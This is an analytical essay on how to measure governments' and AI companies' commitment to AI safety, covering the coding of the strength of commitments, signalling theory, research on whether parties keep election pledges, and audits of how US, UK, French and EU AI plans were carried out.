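All the scores so far give "AI must be safe for everyone" the same weight as a funded testing institute. Coders can instead record how firmly a text binds its author, by noting the verb (must, should or may) and whether the text assigns the task to a named body, sets a deadline and provides money. Researchers have recently tried this kind of coding on AI companies' safety policies, which set out how developers will decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

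For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could find of twelve developers' policies and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. He ranks wording by strength, from "must", "will" and statements of current practice, through "intend" or "aim" and then "may" or "consider", down to "recommend". A change counts as material if it alters the strength of the obligation, its scope, its trigger, who acts, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result.

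Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document. The share stays between 67% and 78% when any one company is left out.

Coding only the verbs would have missed most of the material changes. Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold as AI progress speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. The next version refers only to "historical rates", so nobody can say exactly when a model crosses the threshold. Microsoft went from reviewing its framework every six months to at least every twelve, using "will" both times.

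Claude models did the first coding, and Zhu decided the disputed cases. Two other Claude models then recoded a sample of 50 commitments. Their agreement with the final codes (alpha) was 0.92 on what had happened to each commitment, but only about 0.6 on whether the company had announced the change, partly announced it or kept silent. No second person coded the texts, so the 0.92 is weak evidence of accuracy.

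*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) codes a single document, the policy that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published in April 2025. The paper sorts the policy's clauses by whether each allows, encourages, requests, demands, discourages or refuses an action by a particular person or group. It reserves "demand" and "refuse" for clauses that nobody can get around.

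Coggins and colleagues found that the document requests some evaluation for three of the 24 risk categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository and demands it for none. A safety advisory group recommends safeguards, but the chief executive can reject its advice or decide without it. The board's safety committee can review those decisions, but the document doesn't require the committee to act, so the researchers code this provision as a request for accountability.

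Recording who can overrule whom is the most useful part of this method, and a count of verbs would not capture it. The top of the scale, "demands", is less useful. Coggins and colleagues found no demands in the policy, partly because it is, in their words, "materially nothing more than a PDF file". The same is true of any voluntary policy, so this rule would not distinguish a careful company from a careless one. Zhu, by contrast, would give "we will evaluate" the top rating. OpenAI also dropped the labels "low" and "medium" for dangerous capabilities, saying they had played no part in its decisions. Coggins and colleagues code this as encouraging the company to release medium-risk models, but "allows" seems closer to the text. They report no measure of agreement between coders, so it is hard to know how often others would choose differently.

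### Strength codes for governments

Coggins and colleagues suggest applying their method to government texts such as America's AI Action Plan. The codes would need changes, because a company's safety policy is mostly about what the company will do, while a government also writes about what companies, citizens and technology ought to do. Zhu counts a sentence only if the company is its subject. A codebook for strategies needs a similar rule, or "AI must be fair" will score at the top of the scale even though it commits nobody to anything. The rule cannot just require the word "we", because governments also make promises in the name of ministries and agencies.

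Money matters more in government texts. A coder should note whether a sum is new, how long it lasts and how large it is relative to the national budget. A coder should also record whether a promise strengthens or weakens safety policy, because "we will abolish the testing requirement" is as firm a promise as "we will introduce" one. The ladder of verbs is also hard to translate. The German *soll*, for example, can mean "should" or "is to", which belong on different rungs.

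The invented passage from the first section shows how the codes add up to a score. Suppose a verb scores 3 for "must" or "will", 2 for "should" or "aim", 1 for "may" or "consider", and 0 if nobody commits to act. A named body, a deadline and a sum of money each add 1, so the maximum is 6.

| Sentence | Verb | Body | Deadline | Money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3) AI must be fair, respect privacy and be safe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
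| (4) New institute to test advanced models, 20 million a year | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| (5) Government will consider labels for AI images | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Sentence 4 gets no point for a deadline, because "a year" refers to how often the money comes, not when the institute opens. Sentence 5 contains "will", but its verb scores 1 because the government commits only to consider. A coder who only looked up verbs in a list would give sentences 3 and 5 three points each, and would also give full marks to sentence 1, the forecast that AI "will create jobs in every region".

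Adding up the points brings back some of the problem with salience. A neighbouring government that promised to consider ten safety measures would score 10, twice as much as the one with the funded institute. Reporting the strongest provision, or the number of provisions that score 4 or more, is better. The weights are also arbitrary, since no theory establishes that a deadline should count exactly as much as a budget. A ranking therefore deserves attention only if it holds under reasonable changes to the weights.

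Strength codes are probably most useful for comparing successive versions of one government's strategy, as Zhu did with companies, because the drafting style and language usually stay much the same. If the next edition of the invented strategy said that an institute "could" test advanced models and left out the 20 million, sentence 4 would fall from 5 points to 2, but the narrow safety score by sentence would stay at 20%.

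## Do governments do what their documents say? The record on manifestos

Coders can separate firm promises from vague ones, but that doesn't show whether governments keep the firm ones. The longest record comes from election manifestos, which political scientists have compared with laws and budgets since the 1960s.

### When a promise carries information

A written promise is evidence of a government's intentions only if a government that didn't mean it would have had a reason not to make it. Suppose two governments are deciding whether to promise an institute for testing AI models, which would cost 20 million. Government A thinks the institute is worth 30 million to the country, and government B thinks it is worth 8 million. Either would gain goodwill worth 5 million from allies and investors by making the promise. If there is no penalty for breaking the promise, both will put it in their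 strategies, although only A will build the institute.

Now suppose a government that breaks its promise loses votes or reputation worth 10 million. B would lose 5 million overall by promising and not building, and 7 million by promising and building, so it makes no promise. A still makes one, so a reader can tell the two governments apart.

The political scientist James Fearon called this kind of signal "tying hands" in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). Leaders tie their hands by creating "audience costs", which they suffer later, mostly from their own public, if they don't follow through. They can instead sink costs by paying up front, for instance by mobilising troops. If B had to build the institute before announcing it, it would spend 20 million to gain 13 million in value and goodwill, so it wouldn't build it. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

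A penalty can also change what a government does. If the goodwill and the penalty were each worth 15 million, B would come out 3 million ahead by making the promise and keeping it. A high safety score would then correctly predict what B will do but overstate how much B values safety. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating these two effects, signalling and commitment, which scholars of international relations had often confused.

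Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two kinds of cost. Installment costs fall due over time, and reducible costs are incurred at the start but can be partly recovered later. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds made a signal more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs did so even when they were low.

In 2023 CSET, the Georgetown centre that runs the AGORA archive, applied these ideas to AI in a brief called *Decoding Intentions*. The brief defines a credible signal as a pledge or action for which policymakers will suffer political, reputational or monetary loss if they back down. It discusses how rival states can avoid misreading one another, and recommends including costly signals in planning exercises with allies and competitors. It also warns that signals can be noisy, and that transparency can conflict with privacy and security. This conflict is acute in AI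 safety, because a government that published exactly how it tests models for weapons risks would make its work easier to verify but might also help people evade the tests.

CSET wasn't trying to score documents, but its definition suggests that coders could usefully ask what a government would lose if it failed to act on a sentence. For most sentences about trustworthy AI, it would lose nothing, because nobody could show that it had broken its word.

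### Policies adopted for the sake of legitimacy

A government can also write things it will never act on without meaning to deceive anyone. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue that organisations often adopt formal structures because others expect it. Conforming brings them legitimacy and resources and helps them survive, whether or not the structures help them do their work. To keep up appearances, organisations relax their internal controls, and their formal policies come to differ from what their staff do every day, which sociologists call decoupling.

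On this account, a ministry might publish an ethics framework for AI because all its neighbours have one, while procurement officials keep buying software as before. This would help explain the gap Faveri and Bhasin found between ethical language and practical measures.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, describe a second kind of decoupling, which they call symbolic implementation. Organisations now face more pressure to match their practices to their policies, and some do so without getting closer to the goal the policies were meant to serve. In symbolic adoption, by contrast, the policy stays on paper. The invented strategy's testing institute could fail in either way. The government might never provide the 20 million a year, or the institute might open, hire staff and publish reports that no AI company acts on. Coders couldn't detect either failure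 by reading the strategy, and an auditor who checked only whether the government had spent the money would miss the second.

### How researchers check election pledges

*The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) is the largest comparison of election promises, covering more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries. A sentence counts as a pledge only if it promises a single, specific step or result and researchers can check afterwards whether it happened.

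Verb strength matters less in coding pledges than in coding AI companies' policies. Thomson and colleagues accept "we support" and "we favor" as well as "we will", as long as the party backs the action unequivocally. But they exclude "we will ensure that our government shows respect for families", because nobody could test it. The passage from the invented AI strategy contains four pledges. Three are in sentence 2 (to train 10,000 specialists, build two computing centres and open public data), and the only one about safety is in sentence 4 (to fund the testing institute). The promise that AI must be safe for everyone doesn't count because it isn't testable, nor does the statement that the government will "consider" labelling AI images, because that isn't unequivocal support.

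The researchers then looked for evidence in laws, ministerial decrees, budget data and other sources, and rated each pledge as fully, partially or not fulfilled. Coders agreed more often on these ratings (93%) than on which statements were pledges (74%), but a country specialist had given all the coders the same evidence for the ratings.

Parties that entered government kept most of their pledges at least in part. The detailed figures below come from the accepted manuscript, which covers a slightly smaller set of 18,743 pledges and 54 campaigns.

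| Pledges by governing parties | Number | Fulfilled at least partially |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 countries | 8,547 | 59% |
| UK, single-party majority governments | 575 | 86% |
| Sweden, single-party minority governments | 129 | 87% |
| Sweden, majority coalition | 135 | 68% |
| All countries, promises to keep things as they are | 755 | 89% |

Promises to keep things as they are, shown in the last row, are usually easy to fulfil. Without them, the overall rate falls to 56%. Rates were lowest in Ireland, Bulgaria, Austria and Italy, and US presidents' parties kept just over 60%. In the 14 countries sampled in *Retrospective pledge voting* (Matthieß 2020), single-party governments kept between 45% and 92% of their pledges, and parties in coalitions kept between 23% and 83%.

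### Why parties break promises

Sharing power makes the largest difference to whether parties keep their pledges. Thomson and colleagues estimate that the odds of a party fulfilling a pledge are 66% lower in a majority coalition than in a single-party majority government, after allowing for economic growth, time in office and other factors. A party that would keep 80% of its pledges governing alone (odds of 4 to 1) would keep about 58% in such a coalition (odds of about 1.4 to 1).

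Single-party governments were about as good at keeping their pledges without a majority in parliament as with one. In coalitions, the prime minister's party kept more of its pledges than its partners did, but parties were not clearly more likely to keep a pledge if they controlled the relevant ministry. All parties tended to keep more of their pledges when the economy grew and when their government lasted longer.

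A party can break a promise it meant to keep, because a coalition partner blocked it, the money ran out or the government fell. So safety scores that failed to predict what governments did about AI might still have accurately measured what those governments wanted.

Parties also make some pledges they have little chance of keeping. Thomson and colleagues mention the Republican Party's regular promise to ban abortion by constitutional amendment, which would require the presidency and unrealistically large majorities in both houses of Congress. They note that such pledges can show commitment to key supporters or leave room for negotiation. A government might similarly promise a global treaty on dangerous AI to please campaigners, knowing that other countries are unlikely to agree.

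The 59% is also hard to interpret without a baseline. In Germany, 45% of the pledges made by opposition parties were fulfilled at least partially, although those parties had no ministers to carry them out. Some of these pledges were uncontroversial, and the governing parties had made similar promises. So governments would have done some of what they promised anyway. A researcher who credits a government with keeping the promises in its AI strategy should check how many of the projects were already under way.

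The closest match to an AI strategy in this research is the coalition agreement, which parties write after an election as a programme for the government they are about to form. The Bertelsmann Stiftung (2018), a German foundation, identified 188 promises in Germany's 2013 agreement, of which the government fulfilled 148 (79%) at least partially and 120 (64%) completely. Coalition partners can drop a proposal during the negotiations if one of them would block it later, which probably raises the rate. The ministries that contribute to an AI strategy may also drop such proposals, but a ministry usually can't bring down the government if its colleagues ignore what they agreed, as a coalition partner often can.

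### Whether parties spend more on what they write more about

Researchers who use Manifesto Project data study emphasis rather than individual promises. For example, they ask whether a party that gives more of its manifesto to defence also gives defence more of the budget when it wins.

Budge and Hofferbert's *Mandates and Policy Outputs* (1990) compared American party platforms with federal spending from 1948 to 1985. They related the percentage of each party's platform devoted to each of 12 policy areas to that area's share of the federal budget two years later, taking into account whether the president was a Republican or a Democrat. They found strong links and concluded that the winning party's platform largely shaped spending. This was surprising because most political scientists thought American parties were too loosely organised to carry out a programme.

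The critique and the reply appeared together three years later in *Party Platforms, Mandates, and Government Spending* (King, Laver and colleagues, 1993). Gary King and Michael Laver easily reproduced the original results. But the theory predicted that emphasis would increase spending for both parties in all 12 areas, and only 10 of these 24 effects were at least two standard errors above zero.

Their main objection was that two series with long-term trends will usually be correlated, even if neither influences the other. Social security and defence, for example, had strong long-term trends in their shares of the budget, and emphasis in the platforms can drift over the same decades. Platforms also change only every four years, so the 36 yearly budgets covered nine presidential terms.

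King and Laver therefore assumed that a new president moves spending only part of the way towards the preferred level each year:

spending this year = (1 − a) × last year's spending + a × preferred spending

If *a* is 0.25, a president closes a quarter of the gap between current and desired spending each year. A president who wants to raise education from 4% to 8% of the budget would get it to 5% after one year and 5.75% after two. Budge and Hofferbert had in effect set *a* to 1, which assumes that presidents get everything they want in their first budget. Once King and Laver included the previous year's spending, only 4 of the 24 effects remained significant, and they expected about one of those to appear by chance. Another looked implausible because emphasis in Democratic platforms seemed to raise defence spending about 15 times as much as emphasis in Republican platforms did.

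Hofferbert, Budge and Michael McDonald replied that a party mandate requires only that platforms and spending correspond, not that platforms cause spending. They also objected that the previous year's budget already reflects the platform in three years out of four, so controlling for it hides part of the platform's effect. Still, they accepted that the correspondence came almost entirely from shared trends. King and Laver (1999), in *Many Publications, But Still No Evidence*, maintained that nobody had shown a causal relationship.

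Budge and his colleagues have a point when it comes to measuring commitment, because a score can track a government's priorities without causing anything. But a score is useful only if it adds to what researchers already know, and anyone who knows last year's budget can predict this year's fairly well. In King and Laver's test, platform emphasis added little to that prediction, though perhaps more than 4 results out of 24 would suggest, since their method may correct too much. They thought a connection between parties' positions and federal priorities probably existed, but was far weaker and more subtle than Budge and Hofferbert had claimed.

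Comparisons of AI strategies with budgets over time have the same problem. Governments probably write more about AI safety than they did in 2017, and most probably also spend more on AI. The two would be correlated even if the strategies had no influence on budgets. Also, a country with one strategy and eight annual budgets provides only one observation of what its government wrote.

### Speeches and later laws

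Budge and Hofferbert had to match platform categories to budget headings, which were drawn up for a different purpose. Researchers in the Comparative Agendas Project avoid this problem by coding speeches, laws, budgets and other records with a common list of policy topics. They can then check whether a topic that takes up more of a government's speeches also takes up more of its later legislation. In 2011, Bevan, John and Jennings made this comparison for British executive speeches and later laws.

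The choice of speech matters, though. The King's Speech lists the bills that the British government plans to introduce in the coming session, and ministers have usually agreed on them beforehand, so a close match with later laws would mostly show that the government followed its own timetable. Researchers would have the same problem with an AI strategy that lists bills already before parliament.

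Campaign appeals are a better test because candidates write them before they hold office. Thomson and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Tracy Sulkin, who found that the issues US congressional candidates emphasised in their campaigns correlated with their later legislative activity. This gives some support for using emphasis as a measure. But a legislator can introduce a bill without expecting it to pass, so legislative activity is much easier to produce than a new law or a larger budget. Similarly, *Searching for Election Effects in US Policymaking and Spending* starts from the premise that researchers widely accept that parties' favourite issues shape their platforms, but that it is less clear whether the parties succeed in putting those priorities into effect.

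### Counting promises and counting attention

Pledge researchers get clearer results partly because they ask an easier question, such as whether a promised institute opened. Researchers who measure emphasis compare the share of a text on a subject with changes in that subject's share of the budget, and the connection is looser. An extra page on safety might announce a new programme or just define machine learning. Budget shares also depend on pensions, interest rates and wars, and they change little from year to year, so there are only small differences for emphasis to explain.

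A fulfilment rate shows how much to trust a specific promise once a government has made it, but it doesn't rank governments by commitment. A government that makes one trivial promise and keeps it gets 100%, while a government that makes ten ambitious promises and keeps seven gets 70%. To measure commitment, a researcher would also have to record the number and size of the promises. The manifesto evidence suggests giving promises less weight when the government is a coalition or is likely to be short of money.

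Counting pledges also leaves out most of the text. If one government's strategy spends three pages on the danger of people losing control of AI systems but promises nothing specific, and a neighbour's never mentions the subject, both score zero. Yet the first government would probably act sooner after a serious accident, because its officials have already thought about the problem, and only a measure of emphasis could have shown that difference beforehand. Emphasis may therefore be the better guide to how a government will respond to events it didn't foresee, although the spending studies offer little direct support for this.

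A precise pledge may be a sign of commitment. In experiments, Thomson and Schneider (2026, *Promises Made, Promises Kept?*) found that politicians lose fewer votes for breaking a vague pledge than for breaking a precise one. Parties seem to know this, because election programmes are noticeably vaguer in countries that depend more on the world economy, where governments have less control over results. A government that names a sum and a date therefore accepts a risk it could easily have avoided, which in Fearon's terms ties its hands a little.

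### Do these findings apply to AI strategies?

There is fairly good evidence that parties lose votes when they break election promises. Matthieß examined 69 elections in 14 countries and found that governing parties that kept more of their pledges tended to lose fewer votes. In a US survey experiment by Thomson and Schneider, respondents punished politicians who had broken a promise, even when told that international constraints had made it hard to keep.

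Nobody votes on an AI strategy, and few voters read one. In Matthieß's account, the press reports what parties promise, voters remember it, and they hold the party responsible at the next election. Even if the press reports a promise about testing AI models, voters are unlikely to remember it, so they are unlikely to punish a government for breaking it. Governments may still follow their strategies. The studies show that parties keep most pledges and that voters punish those who don't, but they don't show that parties keep pledges because they fear punishment. Many parties want the policies they promise. Some ministries presumably want the AI programmes they propose, and they also have to worry about investors, allies and campaigners.

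Limited money and authority may be a bigger problem than the missing voters. *Do regional governments fulfill fewer election promises than national governments?* reports that parties in Quebec kept a smaller share of their pledges than Canadian federal parties did, partly because the province shares powers and revenue with the federal government. A digital ministry is in a similar position when its strategy depends on the finance ministry for funding and on the interior ministry for enforcement. Similarly, Thomson and colleagues found that the prime minister's party had an advantage in fulfilling its pledges, but they found no such advantage for the party in charge of the relevant ministry. Researchers who code strategies could record whether the whole cabinet adopted the text and whether the finance ministry agreed to the spending, since neither is usually evident from the sentences about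 safety.

The manifesto evidence is almost no help in judging governments that face no competitive elections. The 12 countries in the main study are all democracies in Europe or North America. Thomson's *Democratic Mandates* (2027) extends the research to Ukraine, India and mayoral elections in Indonesia, but it is still about representation in democracies. China and Saudi Arabia also have AI strategies. Such governments might keep fewer promises, because their leaders don't risk losing an election over a broken one, or more, because they have no coalition partners to block them. Outsiders may find it hard to tell which effect is stronger, since the evidence that pledge researchers rely on, such as detailed budgets, may not be public.

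AI strategies also often outlast the governments that write them. Thomson and colleagues checked each pledge against the record of the government that took office right after the campaign, and left out governments that lasted less than a year. A strategy with targets for 2030 may pass through two or three governments, and the later ones may have no interest in keeping a rival's promises. Pledges that outlast electoral terms, which Juha Ylisalo discusses in a chapter of Thomson's book, are a closer parallel to such targets than ordinary campaign promises.

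A strategy can contain some safety promises that a government can easily keep and others that are nearly impossible to keep. Thomson and Schneider found that governing parties keep a smaller share of their pledges in more globalised economies, where international rules, mobile companies and foreign shocks limit what a government can do. Most countries have no company that develops the most advanced AI models. Their governments can fund an institute to test those models, but they have little power to make a foreign developer fix the problems the institute finds.

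## Audits of whether AI strategies were carried out

A few researchers and state auditors have checked directly whether governments carried out their AI plans, without relying on the parallel with election manifestos. In these implementation audits, they look for evidence that officials carried out each action in a plan. Most of the audits cover the United States, but others cover Britain, France and the European Union. They give an idea of how often governments act on their AI plans, and of how much the answer depends on what the auditor accepts as proof, though none set out to measure commitment to AI safety.

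### How an audit works

Auditors list every action in the strategy, with the body responsible and any deadline. They then decide what would count as proof, search official websites, budgets and news reports for it, and sort the actions into categories such as completed, in progress and unknown.

An audit's result can depend on what the auditor accepts as proof. Suppose that a year after publishing the invented strategy, the government has appointed a director for its testing institute and opened a website, but parliament hasn't approved the 20 million. An auditor who looks for an official launch would mark the promise as completed, while one who looks for spending would mark it as in progress. An auditor who looks for test results would find none.

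Even listing the actions takes judgement. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, contains more than 90 actions according to GovCIO's *One Year Later* and 103 according to the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. Auditors who split the text more finely get a larger denominator, just as manifesto coders do. CSET's tracker of the plan's key provisions lists who is responsible for each one and what type of action it involves, but not whether it was carried out.

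Pledge researchers leave out promises that nobody can test. Auditors usually keep them, so they need a category, often a large one, for actions that may or may not have happened.

### Forty-five legal requirements

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, audited two US executive orders and one act of Congress from 2019 and 2020. The United States had no single document called a national AI strategy, and the researchers treated these three texts as central parts of one. All three have the force of law, so agencies had less freedom to ignore them than they would an ordinary strategy.

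The researchers listed every instruction that a federal body "shall" do something and identified 45 requirements that had no deadline or whose deadline had passed. They then searched for public evidence, up to November 2022, that each had been implemented. They counted late work as implemented and gave agencies the benefit of the doubt where a requirement was ambiguous.

Their main finding is that they could verify fewer than 40% of the requirements as implemented, but their appendix tables show a much lower rate of 12 out of 45, or 27%. (The main text gives 11, apparently by mistake.) The totals below group the requirements in those tables by whether they had a deadline.

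| | Implemented | Not implemented | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a deadline | 7 | 7 | 12 | 26 |
| Without a deadline | 5 | 0 | 14 | 19 |
| All | 12 | 7 | 26 | 45 |

If agencies had carried out every requirement marked "unknown", the implementation rate would be 84%, so the true rate is somewhere between 27% and 84%. The researchers marked no undated requirement as not implemented. An agency can hardly fail an instruction to "consider" something when there is no deadline and no report due. Governments that write vague requirements therefore avoid a bad score, though they don't get a good one either.

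The researchers' rules also don't clearly separate "not implemented" from "unknown." They would allow either label if an agency had to produce a report by a certain date and there was no public record of it. Their description of the method doesn't mention a second person rating the same requirements, so it is unclear how often another auditor would have chosen a different label.

Auditors also have to decide who was supposed to act. One order required agencies to publish inventories of their uses of AI, but it didn't say whether an agency that used no AI had to publish an empty one. Of the 220 agencies and sub-agencies that the order might have covered, 76% had no inventory. An earlier study had found AI in use at 49 large agencies and sub-agencies, and 47% of those had no inventory. Both percentages are correct, so critics and defenders of the government can each cite the one that supports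 their view.

A count of published plans can include empty ones. The other order required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans on how they would regulate AI, and only 5 of the 41 agencies that Lawrence and colleagues checked had done so. The five include both the Department of Energy, whose plan had "None" written in every section, and the Department of Health and Human Services, whose plan listed 11 laws that gave it authority over AI, 12 priority uses and four planned regulatory actions.

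Lawrence and colleagues think agencies fell short mainly because they lacked expertise, staff and committed leaders, and because the instructions were vague. If they are right, the shortfall is weak evidence that agencies opposed the goals. It is still some evidence about how committed presidents and legislators were, because those who care enough about a goal can give agencies the money and staff to pursue it.

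The audit seems to have changed what agencies did. After the researchers released their findings in December 2022, at least eight published an inventory or an explanation. The researchers welcomed this, but warned that their measures would stop being reliable signs of serious planning if agencies treated them as the goal.

### What the White House claimed and what outsiders could confirm

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, contained 150 requirements. After 90 days, the White House reported that agencies had completed all 21 that were due. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) checked this claim, marking a requirement as implemented only if it found public evidence apart from the White House's fact sheet.

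Stanford HAI's researchers confirmed that 11 of the 21 requirements had been fully implemented, rated another 8 as in progress, and found no conclusive evidence for the other two. The completion rate was therefore 100% by the White House's count and 52% counting only requirements confirmed as fully implemented. The 2024 article emphasised 90%, which includes the requirements in progress, but the institute's later page, *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, gave 52% for the same check. At 180 days, the researchers could confirm 49 of the 69 requirements (71%) that the White House said agencies had completed on time.

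Some of the gap comes from legitimate secrecy. The Department of Homeland Security didn't publish details of agencies' assessments of the risks from AI in critical infrastructure, and Stanford HAI accepts that full disclosure could endanger national security. Even publishing a list of agencies that hadn't finished might show an attacker where to look. The Commerce Department also kept private what AI companies had reported to it about their most powerful models. The researchers found enough public statements and independent reporting to mark that requirement only as in progress. These requirements were among the closest to AI safety in the narrow sense, so an audit based on public evidence will tend to understate work on severe risks especially.

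Secrecy doesn't explain every gap. The Department of Transportation was supposed to have set up a working group on AI, but the researchers found no details about it beyond the White House fact sheet, and it is hard to see what security reason the department could have had for withholding them. A confidential risk assessment and a working group that perhaps never met can have the same label in a table of results.

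Scores for AI companies have the same weakness. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used public disclosures to score 16 companies on the eight commitments that the White House had negotiated in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. For protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Because these files are among a company's most valuable, many of the 11 probably protected them but said little about how.

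Clearer instructions and more attention probably improved agencies' compliance. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) examined how agencies responded to a memo that required them to publish plans for governing their own use of AI. It found that 86% of large agencies had published a plan or a statement that they used no AI, compared with 12% for the regulatory plans in the earlier audit. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the earlier group included many small independent regulators.

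The content of the plans improved less. Of the 42 agencies that filed full plans, 25 reported writing internal guidance on generative AI, but only 14 specified safeguards and oversight for it, and 9 explained how these would work. Counting plans gives a rate of 86%, but counting only the agencies that explained how their safeguards would work gives roughly a fifth.

The Trump administration has since rescinded both the order and the memo, so even a perfect score in 2024 would have been a poor guide to American policy a year later.

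### The AI Action Plan after a year

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) is the most complete audit of the plan that now guides federal policy. It records the status of the plan's 103 recommendations as of 27 August 2026.

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 7 | 7% |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

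The Wilson Center concludes that the administration has made significant progress, since 70 of the 103 recommendations show some movement. But "completed" here only means that the administration finished a public administrative output, such as a piece of guidance. Most of the evidence consists of guidance, calls for information, funding announcements and new task forces. The record is better for recommendations that a department could meet by issuing a document than for those that needed construction, money from Congress, or the agreement of companies and foreign governments.

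The Commerce Department's export programme, set up to help American companies sell complete AI systems abroad, is typical. It received 78 applications but had not publicly named any winners by the cut-off date. Agencies have also chosen federal sites for data centres, but none of the sites has a finished one.

Two of the plan's subjects fall under AI safety in the narrow sense, and the government's record differs between them. It has clearly acted on model evaluation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, has published evaluations of the models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and, with Britain's AI Security Institute, a preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of a third model, Kimi K3. The Wilson Center regards these evaluations and two presidential memoranda as the strongest public evidence of progress on national security. It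 found no public record of how agencies use the results, for example when they buy software or protect infrastructure. All three models are Chinese, so the government may have published the evaluations partly to help American companies compete.

There is less evidence that the plan's biosecurity screening measures were carried out. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous virus. A 2024 framework already requires recipients of federal life-science funding to use suppliers that attest to such screening. The plan called for stronger enforcement and a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. The Wilson Center found neither, though it notes that some of the work may not be public.

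This difference fits the pattern in the rest of the plan. One government office can test a model and publish the results on its own, while enforced screening needs new rules, checks on many suppliers and cooperation among competitors. The two safety subjects therefore don't show that the government neglected safety more than its other goals, and two subjects are too few to calculate a separate rate. They do show a limit of coding the text, because a coder would count both equally under severe misuse of AI and couldn't tell that the government would act on one much more than the other within a year.

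An audit also covers only what is in the plan. Whitford and Dress (2026) write in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the White House's handling of AI security weaknesses has departed from the plan. In June 2026, for instance, the White House restricted foreign access to an Anthropic model, which a count of the 103 recommendations would leave out.

High delivery can also mean weaker regulation. In December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy. Three steps were due on 11 March 2026, but according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), agencies had neither completed nor publicly announced them by late April. An auditor would mark these as failures, though someone who wants states to regulate AI companies might be relieved. Like codes for the strength of a promise, a delivery rate is weak evidence about safety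 unless the auditor also records whether each action strengthens or weakens it.

### State auditors in France and the EU

State auditors can see documents that outsiders can't. For *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), the Cour des comptes, France's national audit office, examined records at about twenty public bodies, interviewed around fifty people, and let officials respond to its provisional findings. Even so, officials had great difficulty reconstructing how much the state had spent on the strategy's first phase (2018–2022). The government may not know some of what outside auditors label "unknown" either.

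The auditors estimated that the state committed €1.27 billion of the €1.53 billion it had planned for that phase, or 83%, but this total does not show the large shifts between subjects.

| Part of the strategy | Programmed (€ million) | Committed (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | 445 | 588 |
| Defence and security | 410 | 366 |
| Public services and data | 154 | 204 |
| Business and the economy | 390 | 114 |
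| Higher education, except doctorates | 128 | 0 |

Research received more funding than planned, and one priority disappeared. If safety had been one of the smaller items, the government could have dropped it and barely changed the total.

For the second phase, from 2023 to 2025, the state allocated €1.1 billion, a third less than it had announced, and had spent only 35% of it by the end of June 2025. The auditors attribute the changes partly to pressure on public finances and partly to the unforeseen rise of generative AI, which the government moved money to support. Responding to generative AI was a sensible reason to depart from the plan, and an auditor who only compares results with promises will penalise a government for adapting in this way.

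The auditors also reviewed a 2018 report by the mathematician Cédric Villani, which led to the strategy, and judged that about a third of his recommendations remained largely undone in 2025. The government never promised to follow all of them, so this figure measures how far it followed his advice more than whether it kept its promises. The auditors classified the recommendations partly using information from the national AI coordinator, the official in charge of the strategy.

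They report significant progress on trustworthy AI, a theme closer to AI safety in the broad sense than in the narrow one. Not everyone considers the question of delivery settled. In July 2026 a member of parliament, Antoine Valentin, asked the government for an account of every objective, including its aim of winning 10 to 15% of the world market for AI built into devices by 2025. He also asked which decisions the government delayed during the eight months when the coordinator's post was vacant (Valentin, 2026, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*).

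In 2024 the European Court of Auditors audited the EU's 2018 and 2021 AI plans, which included a target of €20 billion in public and private investment over 2018 to 2020, and then €20 billion a year for a decade. The auditors found that the European Commission had no proper system for monitoring how AI investments performed, and that it was unclear how much each member state would contribute. The Commission had generally raised its own spending on AI research but had not attracted much more private money. According to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024), the EU also underspent by €600 million because its main research programme started late.

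Without targets for each country, the auditors couldn't calculate a delivery rate even with full access to the Commission's files. They also left out the AI Act, the EU's main binding law on AI, so a researcher who used the audit to judge the EU's commitment to safety would be judging its investment policy instead.

Government auditors aren't guaranteed access either. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, has recommended that 12 agencies fully carry out AI requirements in law and guidance. GAO reported that 10 of the 19 agencies that received recommendations in that review agreed with them. During a later review, described in GAO (2025), the White House's budget and science offices declined to meet the auditors, although the science office sent written comments.

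### Governments that mark their own work

In January 2026 the British government reported that it had met 38 of the 50 actions in its plan from a year earlier (UK government, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, 2026). The prime minister's data science team made the public dashboard that tracks the actions, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*. Readers can look up each action there, which is more openness than many governments offer.

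But the report presents early steps as achievements. It mentions a call for evidence on a scheme for testing AI products under relaxed rules, trials of AI tutors that the government had announced, and an £11 million fund for AI assurance (independent checks on AI systems) that hadn't yet opened for applications. The Wilson Center treats similar American steps as preparation for results.

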